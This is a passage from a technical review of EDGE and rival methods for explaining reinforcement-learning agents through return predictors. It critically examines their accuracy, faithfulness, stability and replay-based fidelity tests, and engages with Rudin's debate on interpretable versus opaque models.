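| Pong | 88.9% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 98.9% |

RUDDER outputs a number instead of a class, so they give its mean absolute error, which is between 0.011 and 0.018 in these games.

Guo and colleagues conclude that EDGE is the most accurate method overall and that this confirms the value of the Gaussian process. But EDGE ties with attention in Pong, and in You-Shall-Not-Pass the rationale network is ahead by 0.1 percentage points, or about two of the 2,000 test episodes. EDGE has a clear lead only in Kick-And-Defend, where it gets about 6 test episodes wrong and the plain recurrent network about 34. That gap is too large to come from the choice of test episodes. However, the table gives one figure per method and no spread, so random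 differences between training runs could still explain part of it.

Guo and colleagues found that the model with 88.9% accuracy in Pong was completely biased towards wins and could not recognise losses. A model that always predicts a win is right only when the agent wins, so about 89% of the 1,880 test episodes were probably wins. The network with attention is also recurrent and reached 99.9%, so this failure isn't evidence that opaque models predict worse.

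These games hardly test the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because nearly every model is close to 100% accurate. One likely reason for the high accuracy is that the predictor sees the whole episode, including the end. In Pong, the last frames may show the ball behind one of the paddles. Cutting off the end of each recording would make the test harder.

The two regression games leave more room for differences. The figures are mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

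| Game | RUDDER | Plain recurrent network | Attention | Rationale network | EDGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.00007 |
| Pendulum | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.009 |

Guo and colleagues claim that EDGE has the lowest error on both games, but in their table it comes fourth out of five in Pendulum, with an error 80% higher than attention's and slightly higher than the plain network's. The table doesn't give the scale of the returns, so it is hard to tell whether an error of 0.009 matters. In CartPole, EDGE's error is about 1/86 of attention's, but this may be less impressive than it looks because the padding may reveal the return.

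None of these comparisons isolates the effect of EDGE's readable layer on accuracy, because EDGE also differs from the plain network in its Gaussian process. A cleaner test would keep the Gaussian process and replace the weighted sum with an unrestricted network. EDGE_x is closer to this test because it lets the weights vary. Its accuracy in Kick-And-Defend was 0.8 points lower than EDGE's, so keeping the weights fixed seems to have helped in that game.

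### More inducing points and a stronger lasso

When Guo and colleagues added inducing points to EDGE in Kick-And-Defend, its accuracy improved and its explanations scored better on both faithfulness to the predictor and fidelity to the agent.

Making the lasso penalty 10,000 times stronger barely affected accuracy. One would expect a trade-off here, because the penalty is meant to shorten the explanation.

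It is too early to conclude that shortening explanations doesn't reduce accuracy, because accuracy in this game is near its ceiling and EDGE can lower the penalty just by rescaling its weights. Counting the weights that are near zero relative to the largest weight at each setting would show whether the explanation got shorter. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. EDGE's 400 weights far exceed that, and even the shortened explanations in the tests contain 10, 20 or 30 steps.

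### Does the trade-off exist?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and criminal records. She argues that simple models often do about as well as neural networks on such data once it is properly prepared. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based mainly on age and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

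She also argues that readable models can lead to better predictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it. Similarly, an investigator who saw that a CartPole return predictor gave high weights to padded steps could fix the recordings, which might matter more than a small difference in error between models.

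Later comparisons on tabular data mostly support her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, and concluded from 68,500 runs that there was no strict trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found no statistically significant average difference between the two kinds of model on any of three common performance measures.

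Studies disagree on whether interpretable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Johansson and colleagues found opaque combinations of models more accurate than decision trees and similar models on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, though the loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model was limited.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, question whether Rudin's argument extends to images, language and strategic games. In these fields, researchers spent decades designing features by hand and got worse results than deep networks that learn their own. People often know which features matter but can't express them in terms of pixels. Crook and colleagues think some fields probably contain patterns too complex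 for simple models, because simpler methods have failed for so long. This is reasonable evidence, but someone could still find a better simple method.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular bird, and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

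Like the bird network, EDGE passes a deep network's output to a similarity measure and ends with a weighted sum. The bird network's reference points are pieces of real photographs that a person can look at, whereas EDGE's inducing points are only learned vectors. In both models, the deep network that determines what counts as similar is opaque.

Return prediction can involve either kind of data in this dispute. A state in CartPole is four numbers, close to the structured data Rudin has in mind, while a state in Pong is 6,400 pixels, closer to the cases Crook and colleagues describe. Hand-designed features may be feasible even for Pong, since Sieusahai and Guzdial built their Atari decision trees on the positions and velocities of moving objects.

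Experiments on neural networks show a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which most connection weights are zero. The researchers looked for the smallest part of a model, or circuit, that could perform a given simple task. At a similar level of general performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary ones. For a model of fixed size, more sparsity made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the model's size improved both interpretability and capability.

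The 16-fold reduction also required more computation. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), training sparse models currently takes much more computing power, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains difficult.

Crook and colleagues propose including development time in the trade-off. When that time is fixed, better accuracy means less explainability for some tasks, but more time can improve both. They add that a fair comparison would give researchers who explain black boxes as much time as those who build readable models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Methods that explicitly optimise for sparse models took significantly longer to train, which provides some support for the role of time. The study compares interpretable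 methods only with each other, so it doesn't measure how far they fall behind opaque ones. A dataset's characteristics could be used to predict which methods would do well in the regression tasks, but there was no stable ranking in the classification tasks, which is another reason not to generalise from EDGE's three win-or-loss games.

The apparent size of the trade-off also depends on how one measures interpretability. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) measures it by how many training examples a reader has to inspect. The paper's model, KernelICL, bases each prediction on a weighted set of training examples, much as a Gaussian process does. Its most accurate settings spread the weight over the equivalent of 11 to 29% of the examples, and shortening the list lowers accuracy. If EDGE explained its Pong predictions this way, with the weight spread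 over 10% of its training data, a reader would have to inspect 2,150 episodes.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) summarises user studies by Herm and colleagues in which participants found a neural network explainable once it came with post-hoc explanations. These results count against Rudin's position only if explanations that people find clear are also correct, which she disputes.

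### Equally accurate predictors with different explanations

Rudin expects readable models to do well because a finite dataset often allows many models whose accuracy is close to the best. She calls the set of all such models the Rashomon set and argues that if it is large and varied enough, it probably contains a readable one. Crook and colleagues object that she doesn't show that these sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. They add that a large enough decision tree is no longer readable, and that a simple, accurate model may exist but be impossible to find in a reasonable time.

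But even where her argument succeeds, it creates a problem for anyone who wants to know what decided an episode. If many models are equally accurate, they may give different explanations. In the key-and-lamp game, a predictor can put all its weight on the key, on the lamp or, if it has memory, on the door step. Every one of these predictors is right about every recorded episode. They differ only when someone removes the bulb and the agent, key in pocket, opens the door in the dark:

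| Step with all the weight | What its value depends on | Error on recordings | Prediction without the bulb (true return: 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (key) | Taking the key | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (lamp) | The lamp | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (door) | Memory of taking the key | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (door) | Memory of the lamp | 0 | 0 |

The last two predictors even have identical step weights. Testing on new recordings of the same agent wouldn't distinguish any of the four predictors, because the key and the lamp would still always match. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) quotes the general point that models fitted to the same data can perform similarly well on tests but disagree outside the range of that data.

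Rudin gives a real example of the same confusion. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a model could reproduce the predictions by using race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history, which Rudin thinks entirely possible.

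Additive models, which are supposed to be easy to read, can also be almost equally accurate when fitted by different algorithms. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared nine such algorithms on ten datasets. On average, the best four differed by less than 0.2% in how well they ranked positive cases above negative ones, so the paper advises against choosing between them by accuracy alone. Small differences in accuracy can also mislead. In Early and colleagues' key task, the model that predicted returns best did not give the best step rewards.

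Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, because experts can choose one that they find interpretable. This makes sense in her setting because the chosen model makes the decisions, so the features it uses are the real grounds for them. A return predictor does not make the agent's decisions, so an investigator who chooses the lamp model over the key model changes the explanation of the games without changing how the agent plays.

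## Comparison with post-hoc and attention-based explanations

Post-hoc explanation doesn't restrict the form of the return predictor. An investigator can train an ordinary recurrent network on the recorded episodes, then use an attribution method to divide each prediction among the inputs. Attribution methods can divide the same prediction differently, even when we know exactly what the predictor computes.

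The agent with two chances to score is a convenient test case. Its return is $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, so a network that computes $F$ predicts the return without error. If the agent takes both chances, then $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the network predicts 1.

### Dividing one prediction between two steps

The simplest method measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each input. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, give the usual formula:

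$$w_i = \left| \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A time step usually contains many inputs, so the investigator also has to combine their scores, for example by adding them. In the episode where the agent takes both chances, $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, and $F$ stays at 1 if either input changes slightly. Both gradients are therefore 0, although the agent would have scored nothing if it had taken neither chance.

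Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the one-input version of the same function, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, but its gradient at 2 is 0. Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

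$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both derivatives are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each chance gets 0.5. The two numbers add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, as they always do with this method. In practice, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line.

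Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, use masking instead of gradients. The investigator masks every step of the episode, restores the steps one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. A step's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If $F(S)$ is the prediction with only the steps in $S$ unmasked, the value of step $t$ is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \not\ni t} \frac{|S|!\,(T - |S| - 1)!}{T!} \Big[ F(S \cup \{t\}) - F(S) \Big]$$

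Whichever chance is added back first raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5.

A 200-step episode has $2^{200}$ subsets of its steps, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Bento and colleagues therefore sample subsets at random and fit a weighted linear model to the resulting predictions. The model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. They also merge old steps that seem unimportant. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the sequence, splits it in two at each point, and computes the Shapley value of each part, which takes only four predictions. Once the earlier part's value falls below a threshold, the algorithm treats that part as a single step.

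In a bank's fraud-detection model, merging early steps that had little combined effect on the prediction shortened flagged sequences to 10% of their length. Merging is riskier for games. If an early save adds 0.4 to the predicted return and an early mistake subtracts 0.4, their effects cancel out, and the algorithm could merge two important steps.

*RUDDER* credits each step with the change in the predicted return once the network has read that step:

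$$h_t = F(x_{1:t}) - F(x_{1:t-1})$$

If unseen steps count as 0, the prediction goes from 0 to 1 after the first chance and stays there, so the credits are 1 and 0. RUDDER's ideal network would instead predict the expected return given the steps so far. Its prediction starts at 0.75, because the agent scores in three of the four equally likely cases, and rises to 1 after the first chance. The credits are then 0.25 and 0, and the starting prediction accounts for the other 0.75. If the agent missed the first chance and took the second, the credits would be −0.25 and 0.5.

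*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) notes that in RUDDER, the starting prediction and the credits add up to a real network's final prediction, which only approximates the return.

| Method | First chance | Second chance | What the number measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change at this step |
| Removing one step | 0 | 0 | Effect of losing this step and keeping the rest |
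| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | Share of the rise when all steps grow together from the baseline |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average effect of adding this step, over all orders |
| Differences, unseen steps set to 0 | 1 | 0 | Effect of adding this step to the earlier ones |
| Differences in expected return | 0.25 | 0 | Change in the expected return once this step is known |

All of these numbers describe $F$ correctly, so the choice among them depends on the question. The second row shows that the agent would still have scored without its first chance, because the other chance would have been enough. Either of the last two rows shows when the result became certain. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are suitable for dividing credit.

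### Baselines and impossible episodes

Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Suppose a game's return is the number of keys or the number of chests the agent finds, whichever is smaller, and the agent finds one key and three chests. Integrated gradients give the key all the credit, because the number of keys limits the return. Shapley values split the credit equally between the key and the chests, because neither is worth anything without the other. The function and numbers in this example come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one result.

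They also prove that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients are the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers gave counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new uniqueness results from other sets of requirements. But treating interchangeable inputs alike isn't obviously desirable for an episode. Although the two chances are interchangeable in $F$, one comes before the other, and an investigator may care which one settled the result.

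The choice of baseline can matter more than the method. Bento and colleagues mask a step by replacing its features with their averages over the training data. In the game with two chances, this makes the fully masked episode $(0.5, 0.5)$, for which $F$ is already 1. Restoring either chance doesn't change $F$, so both Shapley values are 0, as are integrated gradients from this baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose prediction is close to zero, which would rule out $(0.5, 0.5)$. It is less clear what a neutral episode would be for Pong.

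Masking can also produce episodes that could never happen. In the key-and-lamp game, hiding the key while leaving the lamp lit creates an episode unlike any in the recordings. Two networks could make the same predictions on every recorded episode but different predictions on this one, and so have different Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect such combinations could distort the attributions.

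Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't solve the suppressor problem either. In the game with the light sensor, the predictor subtracts the daylight reading taken during the walk from the later lamp reading, so both methods, with a baseline of 0, give the walk a contribution of $-d$.

Post-hoc methods have one clear advantage over EDGE's step weights, because they assign credit to the inputs of the recurrent network. If the network sees a key at step 1 and remembers it until the last step, masking step 1 removes that memory, so step 1 gets the credit. EDGE's weights apply after the recurrent network, so the last step could get the credit instead.

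Guo and colleagues object that post-hoc methods usually approximate the network with a simpler model, which introduces errors. This objection applies to TimeSHAP, which fits a linear model, but not to gradients, integrated gradients or RUDDER, which use the network's own derivatives or predictions. Guo and colleagues left out methods that mask inputs on the grounds that these were mainly for image networks, but TimeSHAP, a masking method for recurrent networks, had appeared the year before.

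### Models that weight or select steps

Attention networks and rationale nets avoid the need for a separate attribution method. Guo and colleagues write both as

$$\hat{y} = g\big(\theta(x) \odot x\big)$$

where $\theta$ computes a weight for each step, $\odot$ multiplies each step by its weight, and $g$ predicts the return from the result. In an attention network, the weights are positive and add up to 1. In a rationale net, each weight is 0 or 1, so the network either keeps a step or drops it. The weights serve as the explanation, and they can differ from episode to episode.

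Guo and colleagues argue that these weights need not reflect what $g$ uses. For example, $\theta$ might give step 1 a weight of 0.9 and step 2 a weight of 0.1. If $g$ discards the value from step 1 and multiplies the value from step 2 by 10, the prediction depends entirely on step 2, despite its lower weight.

A rationale net can still give misleading explanations even though $g$ never receives the dropped steps, because $\theta$ reads the whole episode before selecting which steps to keep. In the key-and-lamp game, $\theta$ could keep only the walk when the lamp is lit and only the door when the lamp is dark, and $g$ could predict a win whenever it receives the walk. Every prediction would be right, but the explanations would point to two steps at which the agent always does the same thing. Guo and colleagues tested the original rationale net because training an improved version requires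 information that their recordings don't contain.

In the same notation, EDGE is $g(f(x))$, with the readable part $g$ at the end. The contrast with attention is smaller than these formulas suggest. In the networks that *Attention is not Explanation* tests, a recurrent network first turns the inputs into hidden states $h_t$, and the attention weights $\alpha_t$ multiply those states:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big( \beta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t \Big)$$

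Only one layer, with coefficients $\beta$ and output function $\sigma$, comes after the weights. Guo and colleagues' attention baseline uses the same common "tanh" form of attention, so its weights probably also come late in the network. If so, the main difficulty is that each hidden state contains information about other steps, which is also a difficulty for EDGE.

### The dispute over attention weights

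*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace) uses language tasks to test two properties that attention weights should have if they explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, $\tau$ between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37 in a recurrent network that reads in both directions, and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately and averages the results. On newsgroup posts, it was about 0.1 for the recurrent network and 0.65 for the simpler one.

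To test the second property, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. For one negative review, the network put a high weight on the word "waste". They found very different weights, with the emphasis on "was", that gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

Guo and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that attention weights are unfaithful, but they also cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, for the same claim. There are reasonable arguments in defense of attention. In the game with two chances, a network could put all its weight on the first chance or all on the second and correctly predict 1 either way. Each set of weights would point to something sufficient for the result. The existence of the second set would show only that the first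 doesn't identify the sole reason for the prediction, not that a network with the first set had ignored the first chance.

The other measures of importance are also open to question. Plain gradients and removing one step both assign 0 to both chances, so attention weights that disagree with them aren't necessarily wrong. Jain and Wallace accept that these measures are insufficient on their own. But the two measures agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, and attention agreed with gradients much better in the network that processes words separately. This suggests that much of the problem arises because recurrent networks mix information between words, so that the hidden state at "was" may well contain information about "waste".

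For an attention network that predicts returns, masking a step would therefore be a more direct test of its importance than reading its weight.

### Faithfulness in the EDGE experiments

Guo and colleagues tested faithfulness to the predictor by keeping the $K$ highest-ranked steps of an episode, with $K$ equal to 10, 20 or 30, and setting all other states and actions to 0. For a win-or-loss game, the score is

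$$-\log F_c(E \odot X)$$

where $E$ is 1 at the chosen steps and 0 elsewhere, and $F_c$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the true result. Lower is better. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. For continuous returns, the score is the absolute difference between the predictions for the masked and the full episode.

The post-hoc methods in the comparison were RUDDER and six gradient-based methods, including plain and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients had the best overall score of the six. EDGE scored best in most settings, and neither attention nor the rationale net consistently beat the post-hoc methods. Guo and colleagues take this to confirm that the explanation belongs at the end of the model, not in front of it. But EDGE also differs from the other models in its Gaussian process, so the comparison doesn't test the effect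 of the weights' position separately.

In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the gradient-based method scored better than EDGE. Guo and colleagues call this a corner case and leave explaining it to future work. Predictive accuracy can't explain the difference, because the two models were equally accurate in that game.

EDGE's advantage over gradient methods in Pong is hard to interpret because the network those methods used couldn't recognise losses. Guo and colleagues suspect that this failure is why all six gradient methods scored similarly there. Kick-And-Defend is therefore the only one of the three win-or-loss games in which EDGE clearly beat the gradient methods and both predictors worked. Guo and colleagues report a similar overall trend in CartPole and Pendulum.

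The score itself has several weaknesses:

- It uses the true result, not the predicted one. If a predictor wrongly gives a loss a probability of 0.05, an explanation that preserves this prediction perfectly scores a poor 3.0.
- Each method's score comes from its own predictor, and a network may react to 170 or more blank steps in ways that have nothing to do with the quality of the explanation. Keeping $K$ random steps for each predictor would show how large this effect is.
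- It tests only whether the chosen steps are sufficient. In the game with two chances, keeping either one preserves the prediction of 1, so both choices get a perfect score.

Later results on agent episodes don't support a fixed ranking of the methods. In the random-network task from the AIRS paper (2023), attention picked slightly better steps than integrated gradients, which did no better than plain gradients. That experiment measured fidelity to the agent. Guo and colleagues found that a good faithfulness score didn't always mean good fidelity.

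### Stability

The stability test adds a small random disturbance $\epsilon$ to the episode and measures how much the explanation $E$ changes in proportion:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon} \left[ \frac{\lVert E(X) - E(X + \epsilon) \rVert_2}{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_2} \right]$$

Guo and colleagues disturb only states and actions with continuous values. The standard deviation of the disturbance is 5% of the largest range of the input features, and they average over ten disturbances. A score of 0 is perfect.

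Because EDGE's weights are constant, the numerator is always 0, and EDGE gets a perfect score of 0 in every game. A fixed list of 200 random numbers, chosen without using any episode data, would get the same score. The gradient methods also scored 0 in Pong, even though their network failed to recognise losses.

The test can be informative for explanations that depend on the episode. Suppose $x_2 = 0.5$ in the game with two chances and noise moves $x_1$ from 0.49 to 0.51. The sum crosses 1, so the plain gradient for $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0, although the prediction rises only from 0.99 to 1. The integrated gradient only rises from 0.49 to about 0.505. But a good explanation should change when the events change. If the agent misses the first chance and takes the second, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of 0 assign 0 and 1 to the two chances instead of 0.5 each, while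 a constant weight vector stays the same.

EDGE_x was less stable than EDGE. Guo and colleagues suggest stronger regularisation or more training data as a remedy.

### Run times

Guo and colleagues measured how long each model took to make one pass through the training data and to explain one episode.

| Method | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RUDDER | 7:05; 0.002 s | 2:49; 0.0002 s | 1:57; 0.0001 s |
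| Integrated gradients | 16:15; 0.02 s | 4:41; 0.172 s | 2:54; 0.132 s |
| Attention | 6:49; 0.002 s | 2:43; 0.0003 s | 1:55; 0.0001 s |
| Rationale net | 7:26; 0.002 s | 2:50; 0.0002 s | 2:02; 0.0002 s |
| EDGE | 7:20; 0.002 s | 3:40; 0.0002 s | 3:08; 0.0002 s |
| EDGE_x | 7:42; 0.007 s | 3:50; 0.011 s | 3:31; 0.009 s |

Integrated gradients took 860 times as long as EDGE to explain an episode of You-Shall-Not-Pass, because they need many gradient computations. The difference hardly matters in practice, since explaining all 2,000 test episodes would take less than six minutes, compared with more than 15 hours to train the network.

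The long training times in the second row come from the choice of network, not from post-hoc explanation itself. For the gradient methods, Guo and colleagues used a special LSTM meant to stop the gradients of early steps from vanishing. An investigator could instead apply integrated gradients to a faster recurrent network.

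## Testing whether the named steps matter to the agent

The main objection to reading a return predictor as an explanation of the agent is that a step can predict the return without affecting it. In the key-and-lamp game, the lamp gives away the result of every recorded episode. Let $P(y=1 \mid \ell)$ be the share of wins among episodes with a given lamp state, and $P(y=1 \mid do(\ell))$ the share of wins if someone forces the lamp into that state. Then

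$$P(y=1 \mid \ell=1) = 1, \qquad P(y=1 \mid \ell=0) = 0$$

$$P(y=1 \mid do(\ell=1)) = P(y=1 \mid do(\ell=0)) = 0.5$$

Forcing the lamp on or off still leaves the agent winning half of its games. Forcing the agent to take the key makes it win, and forcing it to leave the key makes it lose, so its probabilities of winning are 1 and 0, the same as in the recordings. The lamp also has these probabilities in the recordings, so telling it apart from the key requires either an intervention or further assumptions.

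*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) uses interventions to separate the observed variables that an agent's actions can affect from outside distractors. Across 12 settings, the method's average precision and recall were both 0.95. In the version of the key game with a light sensor, such a method should discard the daylight, which the agent can't change. It would keep the lamp because taking the key turns it on, but this doesn't show that the lamp affects the return.

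### The replay test

Guo and colleagues go back to the environment to check their model. They could have edited a recording by changing the action at one step and keeping everything else. But a different action would have led to different states and different later actions, so the edited recording would show a game that couldn't have happened. Guo and colleagues therefore replay the game:

1. They take the $K$ steps that the explanation ranks highest and find the longest unbroken run among them. Its length is $l$.
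2. They replay the recorded actions up to the start of the run.
3. They replace the agent's actions with random ones for the length of the run.
4. They let the agent finish the game and compare the new return with the recorded one. The difference is $d$.

If the agent's policy has a memory, it also receives the observations from the random stretch, so that its memory has no gap. The score of the explanation is

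$$\log \frac{l}{T} - \log \frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change in the game's return. Lower is better, so a good explanation names a short run and causes a large change.

Suppose that random actions during a run of 10 steps in a 200-step episode turn a win into a loss. The score is $\log 0.05 - \log 1 = -3.00$. If the run has 20 steps and the return changes by half the maximum, the score is $\log 0.1 - \log 0.5 = -1.61$. Halving the length of the run or doubling the change in return improves the score by 0.69.

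EDGE scored best in Pong and the two MuJoCo games at every $K$ tested, and in most settings in CartPole and Pendulum. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues also tested the steps with the highest values from the agent's own value network, and these scored poorly.

### What the score leaves out

If the return doesn't change, $d = 0$ and the score is undefined. In a win-or-loss game, this happens whenever the random actions don't change the result. The definition gives no rule for this case. A program could replace 0 with a small number, but the average score would then depend heavily on that number. Suppose an explanation always names a run of 10 steps out of 200, and random actions there change the result in 60 of 100 episodes. The average score is −0.23 if the program uses 0.001, and 2.53 if it uses 0.000001.

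Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, a method for improving trained agents, average the change in return before taking the logarithm. In the same example, this gives a score of −2.48 and needs no substitute for 0 unless none of the episodes changes. (They also reverse the sign, so that higher is better.)

The test also ignores most of an explanation whose critical steps are scattered. If the explanation ranks step 57 first and steps 120 to 122 eighth to tenth, with no other neighbouring steps in its top ten, the test randomises steps 120 to 122 and never touches step 57. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would handle several runs of consecutive steps. *RICE* replaces the longest run with a sliding window of fixed width, placed where the average importance is highest. Methods tested with the same window width then differ only in how much they change the return. But a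 single window still can't cover mistakes at steps 57 and 120 without also covering everything in between.

How much the return changes depends on whether the agent can recover. In the game with two chances to score, an agent that takes both can lose either one without changing its return, so neither chance would appear to matter in the replay test. Similarly, a good Pong player may get back into position after a few random moves, so the same random moves can lower a weak agent's return without affecting a strong one's. The random moves also may not be mistakes. Pong has six actions, but the paddle can only go up, go down or stay where it is, so a random action often has the same effect as the original.

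Important steps can also cancel each other out. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *StateMask* that their method may miss helpful and harmful steps that offset each other within an episode. The same can happen within a run in the replay test if random actions remove both a good move and a bad one.

Finally, the test changes actions, so it can't show whether what the agent saw at a step was important. If the agent in the key game tried the door only when the lamp was lit, removing the bulb would make the agent lose, but random actions at step 3 would still not change the return.

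### Random actions in new games

Guo and colleagues' other test uses new games instead of replaying the explained episodes. They used each method to explain 2,000 episodes that the agent had won, and combined the explanations into a list of the 30 steps most often identified as critical. They then ran the agent in 500 games, forced it to act randomly at those 30 steps, and recorded how much its win rate changed. They present this as a way to attack an agent, but it also tests whether the steps matter.

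The table gives the change in win rate in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The p-values in brackets compare each method with EDGE.

| Game | RUDDER | Gradient method | Attention | Rationale net | EDGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | −19.9 (<0.001) | −30.3 (0.003) | −25.3 (0.001) | −29.2 (0.009) | −65.5 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −32.5 (0.19) | −29.3 (0.13) | −33.9 (0.35) | −30.0 (0.04) | −35.1 |
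| Kick-And-Defend | −21.8 (0.02) | −37.9 (0.08) | −41.2 (0.28) | −7.1 (0.003) | −43.5 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large in EDGE's favour if EDGE's steps were really no more damaging than the other method's. Guo and colleagues computed it with a one-sided paired t-test on the three runs. With so few runs, p falls below 0.05 only if the average difference is at least about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the differences.

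In Pong, EDGE passes this test easily. With 30 steps, the win rate fell more than twice as much for EDGE as for the best alternative. With only 10 steps, it fell by 61.9 points for EDGE and by 13.2 for the next-best method, so EDGE's first 10 steps account for nearly all of its effect.

In the two MuJoCo games, EDGE leads attention by 1.2 and 2.3 points, and neither gap is significant. A win rate measured over 500 games has a standard error of up to 2.2 points. Guo and colleagues also ran the test with 10 and 20 steps, which makes 24 comparisons in these games. The p-value is below 0.05 in five of them, printed as 0.05 in another five, and higher in the other 14. With 10 steps in You-Shall-Not-Pass, RUDDER did slightly more damage than EDGE. Guo and colleagues say the significance tests agree with their main results, but most of the tests in the MuJoCo games don't.

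The p-values also account only for variation between runs. Each game has a single agent, so the p-values can't show whether EDGE would have the same lead with a different agent.

Using the same list of steps for every game favours EDGE, whose weights are constant, over its competitors, which can name different steps in each game. In the example with misses at steps 57, 117 and 197, a method could explain all three games correctly and still produce a poor list, because each step matters in only one game. The test therefore measures how well a method finds positions that matter in most games, and may underrate its explanations of single games. The gradient method was also at a disadvantage in Pong because its network couldn't recognise losses.

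### Choosing steps by the policy's own probabilities

An investigator who can see the probabilities of the agent's actions doesn't need a return predictor to choose steps. Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with a rule from an earlier attack by Lin and colleagues, which picks the states where the agent has the strongest preference:

$$\pi(a_{\max} \mid s) - \pi(a_{\min} \mid s)$$

Here $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are the most and least probable actions in state $s$. They ranked the states of each episode by this difference and randomised the actions at the top $K$. The original attack tampers with what the agent observes, so they borrowed only its way of choosing steps. These are the changes in win rate in Pong:

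| Steps | Action probabilities | EDGE | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −50.3 | −61.9 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −61.3 | −64.0 | 0.19 |
| 30 | −62.3 | −65.5 | 0.17 |

The evidence is thin for Guo and colleagues' conclusion that EDGE is better at identifying important steps. Only the difference at 10 steps is significant, and a two-sided test would double its p-value to 0.08. With 30 steps, the simple rule did about twice as much damage as the best of the other return predictors.

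EDGE performed at least as well as the rule, but its main advantage here is that it needs much less access to the agent. It uses only recordings, whereas the rule needs the probability of every action in every state.

The rule can also fail badly when the agent is undecided at a step that determines the result. In the key game, the agent takes the key half the time, so the two actions at step 1 are equally probable and the difference is 0. At the door the difference is 1, because the agent always tries it. The rule would find the door, which does matter, but miss the key.

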